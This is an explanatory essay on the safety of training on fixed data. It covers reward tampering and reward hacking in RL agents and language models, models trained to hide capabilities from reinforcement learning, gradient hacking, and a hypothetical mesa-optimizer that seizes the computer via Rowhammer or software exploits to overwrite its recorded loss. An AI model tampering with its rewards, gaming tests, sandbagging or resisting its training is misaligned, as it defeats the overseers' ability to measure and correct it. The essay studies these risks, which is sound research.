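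With generative models, the outputs become training examples, and the best-known danger is model collapse, a progressive loss of variety when each generation learns from the previous one's outputs. For example, suppose a model is a bell curve, and each generation fits its mean and variance to 100 numbers by maximum likelihood. The developers then discard those numbers and draw 100 new ones from the fitted curve to train the next generation. A sample clusters slightly more tightly around its own mean than around the true mean, so each fit multiplies the expected variance by $1 - 1/100$. On average, about 37 percent of the original variance remains after 100 generations, and less than 1 percent after 500. Rare values disappear early, because a sample of 100 often contains none of them and a narrower curve makes them rarer still.

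Now suppose the only change is that the developers keep all the old data, so the archive begins with 100 real numbers and grows by 100 generated ones each time. The new numbers make up an ever smaller share of the total, and the $k$-th fit multiplies the expected variance by $1 - 1/(100k^2)$. The product of these factors over infinitely many generations is about 0.98, so almost all the variance survives.

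These percentages don't predict what will happen to the next language model, because text does not follow a bell curve and developers filter generated text, mix it with human writing and sometimes check it for correctness. The mechanism is more general, however. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* treats the same problem for predictors, where an estimation error in one round changes the data for the next, and the uncertainty carries over too. A web snapshot resembles the growing archive to the extent that old human text stays online and developers keep collecting it.

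The shrinking bell curve involves no incentive. No generation gets a lower loss by narrowing the data for its successor, and each fit is the best available for the numbers it received. The shift is auto-induced across the series of models, but no training run selects for it. Selection can occur if people choose among models by their results in the world. Suppose the central bank publishes forecasts from five rival models, each covering a different region, and in 2030 keeps whichever scored best on the defaults of the previous three years. This closely resembles one round of population-based training with real depositors as the environment, and a model could win because its warnings led depositors to empty weak banks.

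## Reward tampering when the rewards are already recorded

Reward tampering means raising a score by interfering with the scoring process. A forecaster that causes runs on weak banks raises its score differently, by changing the events it predicts. Tampering seems impossible when the rewards were recorded before training began.

### How an action reaches the reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to show how an agent's actions can affect its reward. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent the quantities it maximises, and circles represent all other variables. Solid arrows show direct causal influence, and dotted arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

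An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise the reward it observes. On the diagram, this requires a directed path from one of the agent's decisions, through the variable that describes the event, to a reward. But such a path doesn't prove that the goal exists, because an arrow only means that one variable may depend on another.

In the textbook set-up, the reward depends on the state of the world and nothing else. Everitt and colleagues give it a second argument:

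$$R_t = R(S_t;\,\Theta_t)$$

The capital $\Theta_t$ stands for whatever determines the reward function in force at time $t$, such as the source code of a scoring program or the weights of a learned scorer. It is unrelated to the model's parameters $\theta$. An action $A_1$ can now affect the reward $R_2$ along two paths. The designers intended it to do so by changing the state of the world, along $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$. The action can also change the reward function, along $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, and this second path creates the incentive to tamper.

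The paper's running example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. The reward at each step is $\Theta^{\text{diamond}}$ times the number of diamonds in the goal area plus $\Theta^{\text{rock}}$ times the number of rocks. Each parameter is either 1 or $-1$ and has its own tile on the grid, which flips the parameter when the agent steps on it. The initial settings reward rocks by mistake. A user stands on another tile and corrects the settings if the agent comes by.

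An agent that maximises observed reward will tamper with the reward function by setting both parameters to 1, then collect rocks and diamonds alike. An agent tampers with feedback if it walks around the user so that the user never makes the correction. Everitt and colleagues count feedback tampering as a form of reward-function tampering, since in both cases the agent ends up with a $\Theta$ that its designers didn't intend.

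Input tampering gives the reward function false information without changing the function itself. In another version of the grid, the agent and the reward function share a view of only four tiles, and the agent can add fake diamonds to that view. The agent gets the highest reward by filling all four tiles of the view with fake diamonds and then visiting the goal area.

None of this covers an agent that exploits a flaw in the reward function without altering anything. Everitt and colleagues call that gaming. The common term "reward hacking" includes both gaming and tampering, and researchers use this broader term in most experiments on language models.

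### Stored rewards and current-reward-function optimisation

Everitt and colleagues model an agent that learns while it acts. They expect many of their results to apply in some form to training on logs, but leave the details to further work.

When learning from a log, the learner's only decision is how to set $\theta$, and it makes that decision after the data have been recorded. The diagram therefore has no arrow from the decision to any recorded $S_t$, $\Theta_t$ or $R_t$. This means the training algorithm cannot tamper with the rewards, provided that the program reads them from storage and that nothing the model computes can corrupt the memory that holds them.

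Reward tampering becomes possible again as soon as a live scorer judges what the system does. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, not to get the answer keys.

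Designers can also remove the incentive from an agent that acts in the world. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea, which they call current-reward-function optimisation, to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007. An ordinary agent at step $k$ tries to maximise the sum of $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ over future steps, so a more generous future $\Theta_t$ is worth having. The alternative agent simulates possible futures and scores all of them with the function in force now:

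$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\,\Theta_k)$$

Because $\Theta_k$ is already settled when the agent chooses its action at step $k$, flipping a parameter tile earns nothing when reward is counted this way. How the agent treats the user depends on how it models its own later choices. If it foresees that a changed reward function will change what it does later, it has a reason to protect the present one, so on the grid it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though the present function will govern all its later actions, it leaves the tiles alone, doesn't avoid the user, and ends up gathering diamonds as intended. Everitt and colleagues prove that the second kind of agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function if that function affects the world only through the agent's actions and scores states of the world without regard to the function's own future settings.

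The current-reward-function agent can step on the tile but gains nothing by doing so. Training on stored rewards does almost the opposite, since the learner can't touch any tile but its objective doesn't limit how much it may come to value tampering. Each stored reward is $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, computed with whichever reward function was in force when the software wrote the record, even if an earlier agent had altered that function.

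### A log that contains tampering

Suppose a warehouse company trains a new shelving robot on logs from its older ones. A robot shelves one parcel per step, and a scoring program sets its reward for that step to the number of parcels shelved times a multiplier, which is normally 1. In a few of the logged episodes, an older robot gained access to the program's settings, used one step to raise the multiplier to 10, and went back to shelving. The learner discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

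Honest work yields a reward of 1 at every step, so its discounted value is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots = 1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Tampering yields 0 at the first step and 10 at every later one, so its discounted value is $0.9 \times 10/(1-0.9) = 90$.

A method that learns a value function works backwards through the records, using the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. Records from after the change show a reward of 10 per step, so the value of shelving in that state is 100. The change itself has a recorded reward of 0 and leads to that state, so it is worth $0.9 \times 100 = 90$. Shelving in the normal state is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 90 = 82$, because the target uses the value of the best next action, which is raising the multiplier. Since 90 is more than 82, the new robot raises the multiplier at its first opportunity, even though it had no access to any multiplier during training.

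This calculation doesn't depend on how often tampering occurs, so a handful of episodes may be enough, and no single episode has to show the whole scheme. If one log shows a robot changing the setting just before a shift ends, and another comes from a day when a technician had left the multiplier at 10, the method can combine the two into the whole scheme.

Other offline methods trained on the same log tamper at different rates. A model that imitates the recorded actions will tamper about as often as the older robots did. A model that takes the total reward as an extra input will tamper almost every time if the engineers set that input to the highest total, because only the tampering episodes reached such totals. A value function won't learn that raising the multiplier increases later rewards if the log doesn't record the multiplier as part of the state. Raising it then looks like a wasted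 step, and the higher rewards afterwards look like chance.

So whether training on a fixed dataset avoids the problem of reward tampering depends on what is in the log. If the log includes tampered rewards, the problem remains, because the learner correctly fits misleading numbers.

Engineers can sometimes repair that column by recomputing every reward from the logged states with the multiplier set to 1. Tampering is then worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, slightly less than not tampering, because the robot loses a step of shelving. This applies the current-reward-function agent's rule to old data by scoring every step with one reward function, regardless of which function was in force at the time.

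Recomputing the rewards doesn't undo input tampering. If the older robot had taped a picture of ten parcels over its camera, the stored frames would show ten parcels, and the original reward function would again return 10. Everitt and colleagues discuss rewards that depend on the agent's entire history or on its beliefs about the world, which could take account of the frames from before the picture went up. A belief-based reward works on their grid because the early observations are accurate, and because they assume a reward function that can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. If the camera was covered in every frame of a log, the log would contain no accurate early observations.

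Feedback tampering is hard to repair for a similar reason. Suppose the scorer is a model fitted to supervisors' ratings, and the older robot hid damaged parcels before the supervisor came round. The ratings are then too high, and any scorer fitted to them will also score too high. Methods that infer what people want from what they say or do need an assumption about how people produce that data. A common assumption is that people act more or less rationally towards the intended task, but Everitt and colleagues point out that this doesn't describe data that an agent has tampered with.

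### A log that contains none

Now suppose that no robot in the log ever touched the multiplier. Let $q$ be the value that the learner assigns to raising it. No record contains that action, so training never fits $q$ to an observed reward. If $q$ is 10 or less, shelving gets its correct value of 10. If $q$ is 12, shelving gets $1 + 0.9 \times 12 = 11.8$, and the robot raises the multiplier. Both solutions match every record exactly. How the network generalises from actions in the log, such as changing a harmless setting, determines which one training produces. The learner can't correct its estimate by trying the action, as a robot learning by trial and error eventually would.

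The dataset contains no examples of tampering, so an estimated value of 12 for it would be a lucky guess, and still below the true value. The robot would raise the multiplier because of an error in that estimate, without having learned why doing so increases its reward.

Errors of this kind are a familiar problem in offline reinforcement learning, since taking the maximum over actions favours the one the learner has overestimated most. To counter this, pessimistic methods lower the estimated value of actions that the log covers poorly. In a simple version, the learner subtracts $100/\sqrt{n}$ from the estimated value of each plan, where $n$ is the number of records of the plan's rarest step. With 10,000 records of shelving, honest work scores $10 - 1 = 9$. A plan with a step that no record covers gets the lowest possible score, so the robot leaves the multiplier alone.

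It does so only because the action is unfamiliar. Pessimism usefully keeps the robot from acting on guesses, but it doesn't penalize tampering as such. With one recorded case of tampering, the plan scores $90 - 100 = -10$ and the robot still rejects it. With two, the plan scores about $90 - 71 = 19$ and beats honest work. The same rule would stop the robot from pressing an emergency button that no logged robot had pressed. A neural network has to estimate how unfamiliar an action is, so it may treat changing the multiplier like the settings changes that robots make every day.

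### Recorded demonstrations of hacking

Developers routinely train language models on logs that they have filtered by reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests what such a filter lets through. In its arithmetic puzzle, the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another with the test that checks it, and it can edit both. A recorded reward of 1 means that the test passed. A separate check, which training never uses, shows whether the model solved the original puzzle. Hacking means passing the test without solving the puzzle.

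The experimenters had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, produce about 16,000 attempts. Nobody asked it to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution, for example by rewriting the test so that it always passed. They then kept the 15,599 attempts with a recorded reward of 1. This common filter discards honest failures but keeps successful tampering. About 1.2 percent of the remaining attempts, fewer than 200, were hacks.

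After fine-tuning on this log, the models almost never hacked. Khalifa and colleagues then trained them with live reinforcement learning on new puzzles, using the test result as the main reward. Several began to exploit the test within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, eventually hacked on 96 percent of puzzles when it gave its most probable answers. When it was trained with the same reinforcement learning but without the fine-tuning, it did not learn to hack, and only two of the eight models in that comparison did.

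The best control removed the hacks from the log before fine-tuning and left everything else unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B's hacking rate then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy tested. A further experiment fixed the dataset at 2,000 examples and set the share of hacks at 5, 10 or 20 percent. Three smaller models started hacking later at 5 percent, and two of them also levelled off at a lower hacking rate.

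Qwen2.5-7B seems to have learned a particular method of hacking from the log, as well as a tendency to hack. Nearly all of its hacks overrode the test. A smaller model that discovered hacking through reinforcement learning alone never did this. It instead changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach.

As in the warehouse example, tampering entered the data as success, because a solved puzzle and a rewritten test were both recorded with a reward of 1. But examining the models at the end of the fixed-data stage would have revealed almost no hacking, because it took live reinforcement learning to bring it out. The models are small and the hacks are crude, single-step edits. The effect is also not universal, since Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero even after fine-tuning on the contaminated log.

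Some models generalise reward hacking from demonstrations to new exploits without any reinforcement learning. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit in coding tasks and testing them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for hacks, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35 percent of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 percent of cases and Qwen fewer than 5 percent, so two models trained on the same examples were similarly able to hack but differed in how readily they did it unasked.

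In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on demonstrations of hacking even harmless tasks went on to misbehave in other ways. Khalifa and colleagues point out that most of the demonstrations were deliberate examples of hacking, so the result doesn't show what happens when a few get in by accident. *Countdown-Code* is closer to the accidental case.

The text around a recorded action also affects what a model learns from it. Anthropic reports a method called inoculation prompting. In one example, researchers train a model on demonstrations of test hacking, but each training prompt asks for the hack, and the resulting model does not learn to hack. Because the prompts ask for the hacks, a model can reproduce them by learning to do as the prompt says.

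### Documents that only describe hacking

A fixed dataset can affect reward hacking even if it contains no rewards and no demonstrations. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of synthetic documents with the help of a language model. One set described a world in which Claude often hacks its rewards, and the other a world in which it never does. Both sets used similar vocabulary, to control for exposure to the words alone, and neither showed a hack being carried out.

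The experimenters continued training several pretrained models on either documents in which Claude hacks or documents in which it doesn't, then gave them office-style tasks with opportunities to cut corners. Their largest model hacked on 4.7 percent of tasks before this training, 9.1 percent after the documents in which Claude hacks, and 3.5 percent after those in which it doesn't. For a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the figures were 4.1, 7.2 and 2.9 percent. However, the second-largest model didn't hack more after the pro-hacking documents, for reasons the experimenters couldn't explain, and the smallest didn't hack less after the others.

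The models' written reasoning changed more. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In the largest model, the share of responses that included reasoning about maximising reward rose from 0.5 to 7.3 percent after training on the pro-hacking documents. It also rose to 2.2 percent after training on the anti-hacking documents, perhaps because some of them described following the user's intent as the best way to get reward.

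The most blatant behaviour Hu and colleagues measured was overwriting the function that tests a program, which is reward-function tampering in the strict sense. It stayed very rare. After a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting, the Haiku model trained on the pro-hacking documents tried it in 0.09 percent of cases, compared with 0.02 percent for the model given no documents. Further, more realistic training reduced the rate to zero or nearly zero, although slight increases in milder forms of hacking remained. The researchers describe the work as preliminary and say they used far more text on the subject than a natural corpus would contain.

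One of their extra experiments is more worrying than these percentages. They took models whose reward-seeking had almost disappeared after ordinary fine-tuning and trained them in a toy environment that encouraged hacking. All of them hacked more, but those that had been trained on the pro-hacking documents showed substantially more reward-seeking than the others. As with the contaminated log, a test before this last round of training would have missed most of the effect.

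Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to put this delayed influence to good use. Models that learn to hack in reinforcement learning can become broadly misaligned, for example by cooperating with malicious users. Telling the model in its prompt that hacking is acceptable can prevent this, so Jose and Stastny tested whether training on documents with the same message beforehand could also prevent it. They generated about 56,000 documents, roughly 200 million tokens, that presented hacking as a way for developers to find and fix flaws. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on an equal mixture of these documents and ordinary text, and then by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that hacking was rewarded.

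The documents appeared to work, since the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended that view in debates, and judged its own hacks more favourably. But it started hacking sooner than the model without documents, and then became more misaligned. On a score that averages ten measures of misbehaviour, the four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five hacking runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The two ranges don't overlap, which gives a p-value of 0.008, the lowest the test allows with so few runs. Earlier hacking doesn't explain the gap well, because both groups ended up hacking nearly all the time and training updates shrink once every answer earns the same reward. In the same environment, the permissive prompt kept misalignment close to that of models that never hacked.

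Part of the gap existed before any reinforcement learning, because the documents had already made the model more likely to sabotage a planned monitoring system in one of the tests. The gap remained when Jose and Stastny left that test out. They suggest that the documents strengthened a link between hacking and misbehaviour that the model had already learned in pretraining. But another set of documents, which tied hacking to a style of moral reasoning, did steer the later training as intended. Jose and Stastny used one base model and one environment, and their corpus was probably small compared with the material that companies use to train models on written principles. A larger or more specific set of documents might protect a model, even though this one made things worse.

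## The hardware and the update rule

Stored rewards are safe from the learner only if its computations cannot corrupt the memory that holds them. The last outcome in the central bank's archive dates from 2019, but the training program reads a copy in the memory of a running machine, which also computes and stores the loss. In some memory chips, rapidly and repeatedly reading one row of cells flips bits in neighbouring rows, a flaw known as Rowhammer. A model whose calculations happened to produce that pattern of reads could turn a recorded 0 into a 1, or change its own recorded loss, without sending anything outside the computer.

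That example is hypothetical, but accidental hardware faults are common in large training runs. Some are silent data corruptions, in which a chip returns a wrong result without raising an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's count of six interruptions from this cause in 54 days of pretraining, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two during Gemini training.

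Ma and colleagues trained identical models on healthy machines and on fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. The healthy machines all gave exactly the same results, so any difference came from a fault. The largest gradient error was 5.1 percent of the size of the true gradient. During pretraining, the loss curves on the faulty machines looked the same as on the healthy ones, but the parameters drifted steadily away from those on the healthy machines. Most models fine-tuned on the faulty machines were about as accurate as those fine-tuned on healthy ones. On one faulty machine, however, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the model scored zero on its question-answering test.

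*LLM-PRISM* (2026), which examines permanent faults in graphics processors, also found that the training loss often looked normal despite the corruption, although faults of the same class sometimes made training diverge. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that the most visible faults aren't always the most harmful. Faults in the part of the network that determines how strongly tokens attend to one another did more lasting damage, while faults in several other parts caused larger but briefer changes in the loss.

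Hardware errors still occur when the data is fixed, but they would be much more worrying if training searched for parameters that exploited them.

### Effects inside and outside the algorithm

In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes (2021) divides the consequences of each step of a running algorithm into two kinds. "Within-universe" consequences happen entirely inside the intended algorithm, assuming the hardware works correctly. They would be the same even if the program ran in encrypted form in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. "4th-wall-breaking" consequences pass through the physical world. When the central bank's model multiplies two numbers, the product that feeds into the forecast is a within-universe consequence, and the heat from the processor is a 4th-wall-breaking one.

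Every computation has physical effects, so Byrnes asks whether those effects help explain why the computation happens. A robot that learns by trial and error may move an arm at random, receive a reward and then make that movement more often. The movement now happens partly because of its physical effects, even if the robot doesn't explicitly predict them. If a model triggers Rowhammer by accident, and no more often than chance, those effects don't help explain the model's computation.

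A model can know about itself without trying to influence what it will have to predict. Byrnes imagines a learner that has to guess its own internal activations from the previous step. It could predict them like any other data, without choosing its present activations to make the next guess easier.

Byrnes recommends training on postdiction, which means guessing something that was settled before the guess, such as a masked word in an old text. A learner might still change the stored answer, so he relies on the update rule to protect against that.

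### The intended loss and the recorded loss

Let $f(\theta)$ be the loss the program is supposed to compute, and $F(\theta)$ the number the machine records. The two are normally equal, but they differ at values of $\theta$ where running the model corrupts the memory or the calculation.

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, works backwards through the program's intended operations and applies the rules of calculus to each. Rowhammer isn't one of those operations, so the result is $\nabla f$ regardless of the loss the machine recorded. Numerical differentiation changes each parameter slightly, runs the model again and measures how the recorded loss changes. This measures $F$, so the result includes any effect of the hardware. The method is impractical for large networks, because a model with a million parameters needs 1,000,001 runs for one gradient.

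A toy case shows the difference. Suppose there is one parameter, the intended loss is $f(\theta) = \theta^2$, and a fault records a loss of $-100$ on a narrow interval near 3:

$$F(\theta) = \begin{cases} -100 & \text{if } 2.99 < \theta < 3.01 \\ \theta^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Gradient descent that starts at $\theta = 3$ with a step size of 0.1 computes a gradient of $2\theta = 6$ and moves to 2.4. Its next step takes it to 1.92, and it continues towards zero. The recorded loss rises from $-100$ to 5.76 on the first step, but this doesn't affect the updates because they never use $F$. Numerical differentiation with a small enough change to $\theta$ gives $-100$ on both sides of 3, so the estimated slope is zero and $\theta$ stays at 3.

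Random search also keeps a point from the faulty interval once it finds one, because no correctly computed loss is below zero. If it tries 5,000 values between $-10$ and 10, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of landing in the interval, it finds such a point more than 99 percent of the time. An evolutionary search that copies the points with the lowest recorded loss and slightly alters the copies will soon fill its population with points from the interval.

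Developers can lose the protection of gradient descent when they choose among saved versions of a model. Suppose they start 400 runs of gradient descent at random points between $-10$ and 10, with the same step size, and save the parameters at every step. About one run in 89 passes through the faulty interval and leaves it at the next step. The chance that at least one of the 400 does so is about 99 percent. If one does, the saved version with the lowest recorded loss will be near 3, and developers who select by loss will keep it. Choosing only among the final versions would avoid this fault, because every run ends near zero. However, real networks finish at many different points, and some could be faulty.

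The function $f$ doesn't change in the example, so the data is equally fixed under random search and gradient descent. The protection comes from the update rule. Selecting by recorded loss weakens that protection, much as population-based training can reveal an incentive that plain gradient descent leaves hidden. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* requires selecting checkpoints only by measurements on fixed data, but this doesn't rule out a corrupted measurement.

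Developers can guard against many such errors by recomputing the chosen version's loss on another machine. In the toy case, a working machine would return 9 instead of $-100$. Ma and colleagues found that a check that takes less computation, based on checksums for matrix multiplication, missed too many faults and raised too many false alarms, and they suggest that recomputation may be the best way to detect corruption. Recomputation wouldn't catch a bug in the loss program, because the second machine would run the same program.

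Byrnes acknowledges that Rowhammer could also corrupt the gradient. If the fault near 3 also set the computed gradient to zero, gradient descent would stop whenever it landed in the interval, in about one run in 89. But no update would have steered it towards the interval, and once there it would not move towards a more reliable version of the fault. The gradient errors that Ma and colleagues measured look like similar noise, with no sign that training steered towards them.

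### Search that uses the machine's arithmetic

OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) demonstrates on real hardware that the choice of update rule matters. A network made only of linear layers should be no more powerful than a single linear layer, because the layers multiply out to one. But computers round numbers very close to zero down to zero, so their arithmetic isn't exactly linear. In the paper's example, two numbers are 0.4 and 0.5 times the smallest number the format normally represents. Adding them and then scaling up gives zero, while scaling each up and then adding gives 0.9.

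The experimenters trained such a network on MNIST, a standard fixed set of handwritten digits. Trained with backpropagation, which ignores the rounding, it classified 92 percent of the test images correctly. They then used evolution strategies, which try random changes to the parameters and move towards those that score well. Accuracy rose to 96.7 percent because the network could now use the rounding to compute nonlinear functions.

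The network in this experiment classified more digits correctly, and nothing corrupted its score. The experimenters had scaled its internal values down into the range where rounding matters, so the search didn't find that range unaided. Still, both methods had the same data and layers, and only the one that measured the machine's actual output exploited a physical effect missing from the intended mathematics.

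Researchers had already fine-tuned language models with evolution strategies, but pretraining needs far more variants per update than they had used. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) made such large numbers practical and pretrained a small model on fixed text. The model uses only eight-bit integers, and its only nonlinearity comes from clipping values outside the permitted range. With about a million variants per update, it reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a small transformer trained by backpropagation. But it needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours, so developers have little reason to switch for ordinary pretraining.

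Such methods may miss some faults. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the update approaches the ordinary gradient of the score if the random changes are small enough for the number of parameters and the score is smooth near the current parameters. A narrow fault far from the current parameters would then have almost no influence. But that score is the measured one, $F$, so a fault that altered it gradually near the current parameters could still steer training.

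Selection by measured score is much more common. In another experiment, Sarkar and colleagues chose the model checkpoint that scored best on a mathematics competition.

### A model that wants a low number in memory

Backpropagation doesn't reward corrupting the record, but a trained model might still try to do so if it had goals of its own. Wei Dai raised this possibility in the comments on *Partial Agency*, in response to Demski's argument that supervised learning changes beliefs to fit the data and not the reverse. Training might produce a mesa-optimizer whose goal is a low value in the memory location that stores the loss. For a long time it would pursue this goal by answering questions well. Once it understood its situation well enough, it might output a string that exploited a flaw in the software or hardware processing its answers, and use it to take over the computer and overwrite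 the loss or the correct answer.

Evan Hubinger replied that he would be very surprised to see this, because he expected mesa-optimizers to have goals that are simple, fast to evaluate and easy to define in terms of their inputs. He compared this to evolution, which gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a desire to spread their DNA, because an animal needs an elaborate model of the world even to represent DNA. A goal about the memory location that stores the loss would similarly require a model of the computer. Hubinger made an exception for mesa-optimizers that deliberately appear aligned during training, which he considered a separate problem.

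Dai answered that simpler goals wouldn't perform as well on sufficiently diverse data, so with enough training and computing power the process should eventually reach a goal about the loss itself. But he thought a deceptive mesa-optimizer might well appear first.

Dai's rejoinder is weaker under backpropagation than under selection by recorded loss. If the clerks sometimes recorded a default wrongly, a forecaster that aims to predict what they wrote will have a lower loss than one that aims to predict what happened. But it can do this without any goal about memory locations. Such a goal lowers the loss further only by making $F$ differ from $f$, and backpropagation doesn't reward that. It also doesn't penalise the goal while the model gives the same answers, so the difficulty is unexercised.

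If the model output an attack instead of an answer, the intended loss would be high and the gradient would push against that output. This helps only if the attack fails to take over the program that computes the gradient. During pretraining, an attack would also have few ways to succeed, because the program uses the outputs only for arithmetic. Software that reads and acts on a finished model's answers can be attacked in many more ways.

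Another commenter on *Partial Agency* suggested that the goal could change after training. An AI that keeps improving its model of the world might start with the goal of giving accurate answers, then learn that a memory location stores the correct answer. Because the two have always matched in its experience, it might come to treat the contents of the memory as the goal. Fixed data wouldn't prevent this, since both goals lead to the same outputs on every recorded example.

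Byrnes hopes that a model trained only on postdiction would never start choosing its computations for their physical effects, because nothing in its training pushes it to consider them. He admits this could fail. Some people who think they may be living in a simulation try to influence whoever runs it, although nothing rewarded their ancestors for doing so. A model that simulated such a person in enough detail might also simulate the person's attempts to break out, and carry out a Rowhammer attack in the process. Byrnes says that he is only slightly optimistic and that his argument isn't rigorous.

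### Gradient hacking

A model could also influence its training without any hardware fault, because each update depends on the model's current forecast as well as the recorded outcome. For the bank that failed in 2009, the gradient was $-0.8$ at a forecast of 20 percent, but it would have been only $-0.01$ at 99 percent. A row that the model already predicts well therefore changes the model's parameters very little, including any that encode an unwanted goal.

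In gradient hacking, which Hubinger described in 2019, a mesa-optimizer would deliberately choose its ordinary outputs so that the resulting updates preserved its own objective. Fixed data doesn't prevent this, because the model only has to control its outputs, not its training examples. Backpropagation doesn't prevent it either, because the algorithm would still be running as intended.

The main obstacle to a model preserving its goal through training is that bad outputs raise the loss, and gradient descent then changes whatever produced them. Suppose a model checks whether its goal has changed and performs terribly if it has. This wouldn't prevent gradient descent from changing the goal, because each update uses only the slope of the loss at the current parameters. An update could change the goal and trigger the terrible performance, and later updates could then weaken the mechanism that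 causes it. Some features of real training might slow this correction. For example, developers often cap the size of gradients, and opposite errors within a batch can cancel.

EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises an attempt to build a gradient hacker by hand. The participants found neither a good example nor a proof that one can't exist.

A model can resist reinforcement learning more easily because it generates its own training examples. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid the actions that reinforcement learning would reward. The strongest of these models kept a capability hidden throughout further reinforcement learning. Supervised training on fixed examples of good behaviour recovered it quickly, in one case raising accuracy from 80 to 98 percent in ten steps. The models could no longer withhold the informative examples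 because the dataset already contained them. But Jang and colleagues had trained the models to avoid exploring, not to resist supervised updates, so the quick recovery is only weak evidence about gradient hacking.

The best evidence on that question is indirect. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* asks whether a model could defeat developers' attempts to find out how capable it is by fine-tuning it on correct answers. It compares this with research on tamper resistance, in which developers try to make a model's safety training survive later fine-tuning. One method, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks and directly adjusts the parameters to withstand them, but a few hundred steps of real fine-tuning can still undo its effects. A gradient hacker controls only its own internal states and outputs, while the developers of TAR also control the optimiser and the data. If they can't find parameters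 that resist fine-tuning, a model of roughly human ability probably can't either.

This makes gradient hacking look hard for current models under supervised fine-tuning, but TAR's failure doesn't rule out resistant parameters. Better methods might find them, and a mesa-optimizer might emerge early in pretraining, whereas developers usually apply tamper resistance after pretraining. One commenter also pointed out that during reinforcement learning a model could acquire a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Supervised training might then fail to remove the backdoor unless the developers knew the trigger. The model wouldn't need to resist updates, because examples without the trigger might produce almost no gradient against the backdoor.

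## Predictions that change what they predict

During training, the bank-default forecaster guesses outcomes that clerks recorded years earlier, so its guesses are postdictions. Learning from a prediction about the future takes more work, as Byrnes points out in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*. Someone who predicted at eight o'clock that a train would arrive early has to wait until after nine, remember what he knew at eight, and work out what he should have concluded from it. Byrnes thinks that people rarely do this, and that brains and language models learn almost entirely by postdiction and become good at prediction as a by-product.

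A settled answer also makes the mathematics simpler. Suppose that 5 percent of the archive's rows for a certain type of bank end in default. A forecast $p$ for these banks has an expected loss of $-0.05\ln p - 0.95\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.05$. The forecast has no effect on the 0.05, so the forecaster only has to estimate a number. But if depositors read the forecast and react to it, the default rate becomes a function $q(p)$, and the forecast is correct only if

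$$p = q(p)$$

The forecast now appears on both sides of the equation. A solution, called a fixed point, is a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it.

There may be one fixed point, several or none. A continuous $q$ always has at least one, but a sharp threshold can eliminate them all, as can a label defined as the opposite of the model's own yes-or-no answer. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent risk of death without the extra care and a 20 percent risk with it. A forecast above 70 percent therefore leads to a death rate of 20 percent, and any other forecast leads to 90 percent, so no forecast is correct. Gradient descent on the latest results would keep moving the forecast back and forth across the threshold.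 The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70 percent, which withholds the extra care and causes the most deaths.

### Publishing the bank forecast

Now suppose the central bank publishes its forecasts, and depositors react so that a forecast of $p$ produces the default rate

$$q(p) = 0.05 + 0.9\,(3p^2 - 2p^3)$$

The expression in brackets rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. A small forecast alarms almost nobody, but in the middle of the range each extra percentage point leads many more depositors to withdraw their money. A forecast of zero gives a rate of 5 percent, the same as in the archive, which comes from years when the central bank published nothing. A forecast of 27 percent gives about 21 percent.

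Setting $p = q(p)$ and rearranging gives $(p - 0.5)(1.8p^2 - 1.8p + 0.1) = 0$, so the fixed points are about 0.059, 0.5 and 0.941. The expected log loss of a correct forecast is $-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is the same for $p$ and $1-p$. It is 0.693 at the middle fixed point and 0.224 at each of the outer two. Minimising the loss therefore does not select between a world in which about 6 in 100 of these banks fail and one in which about 94 do.

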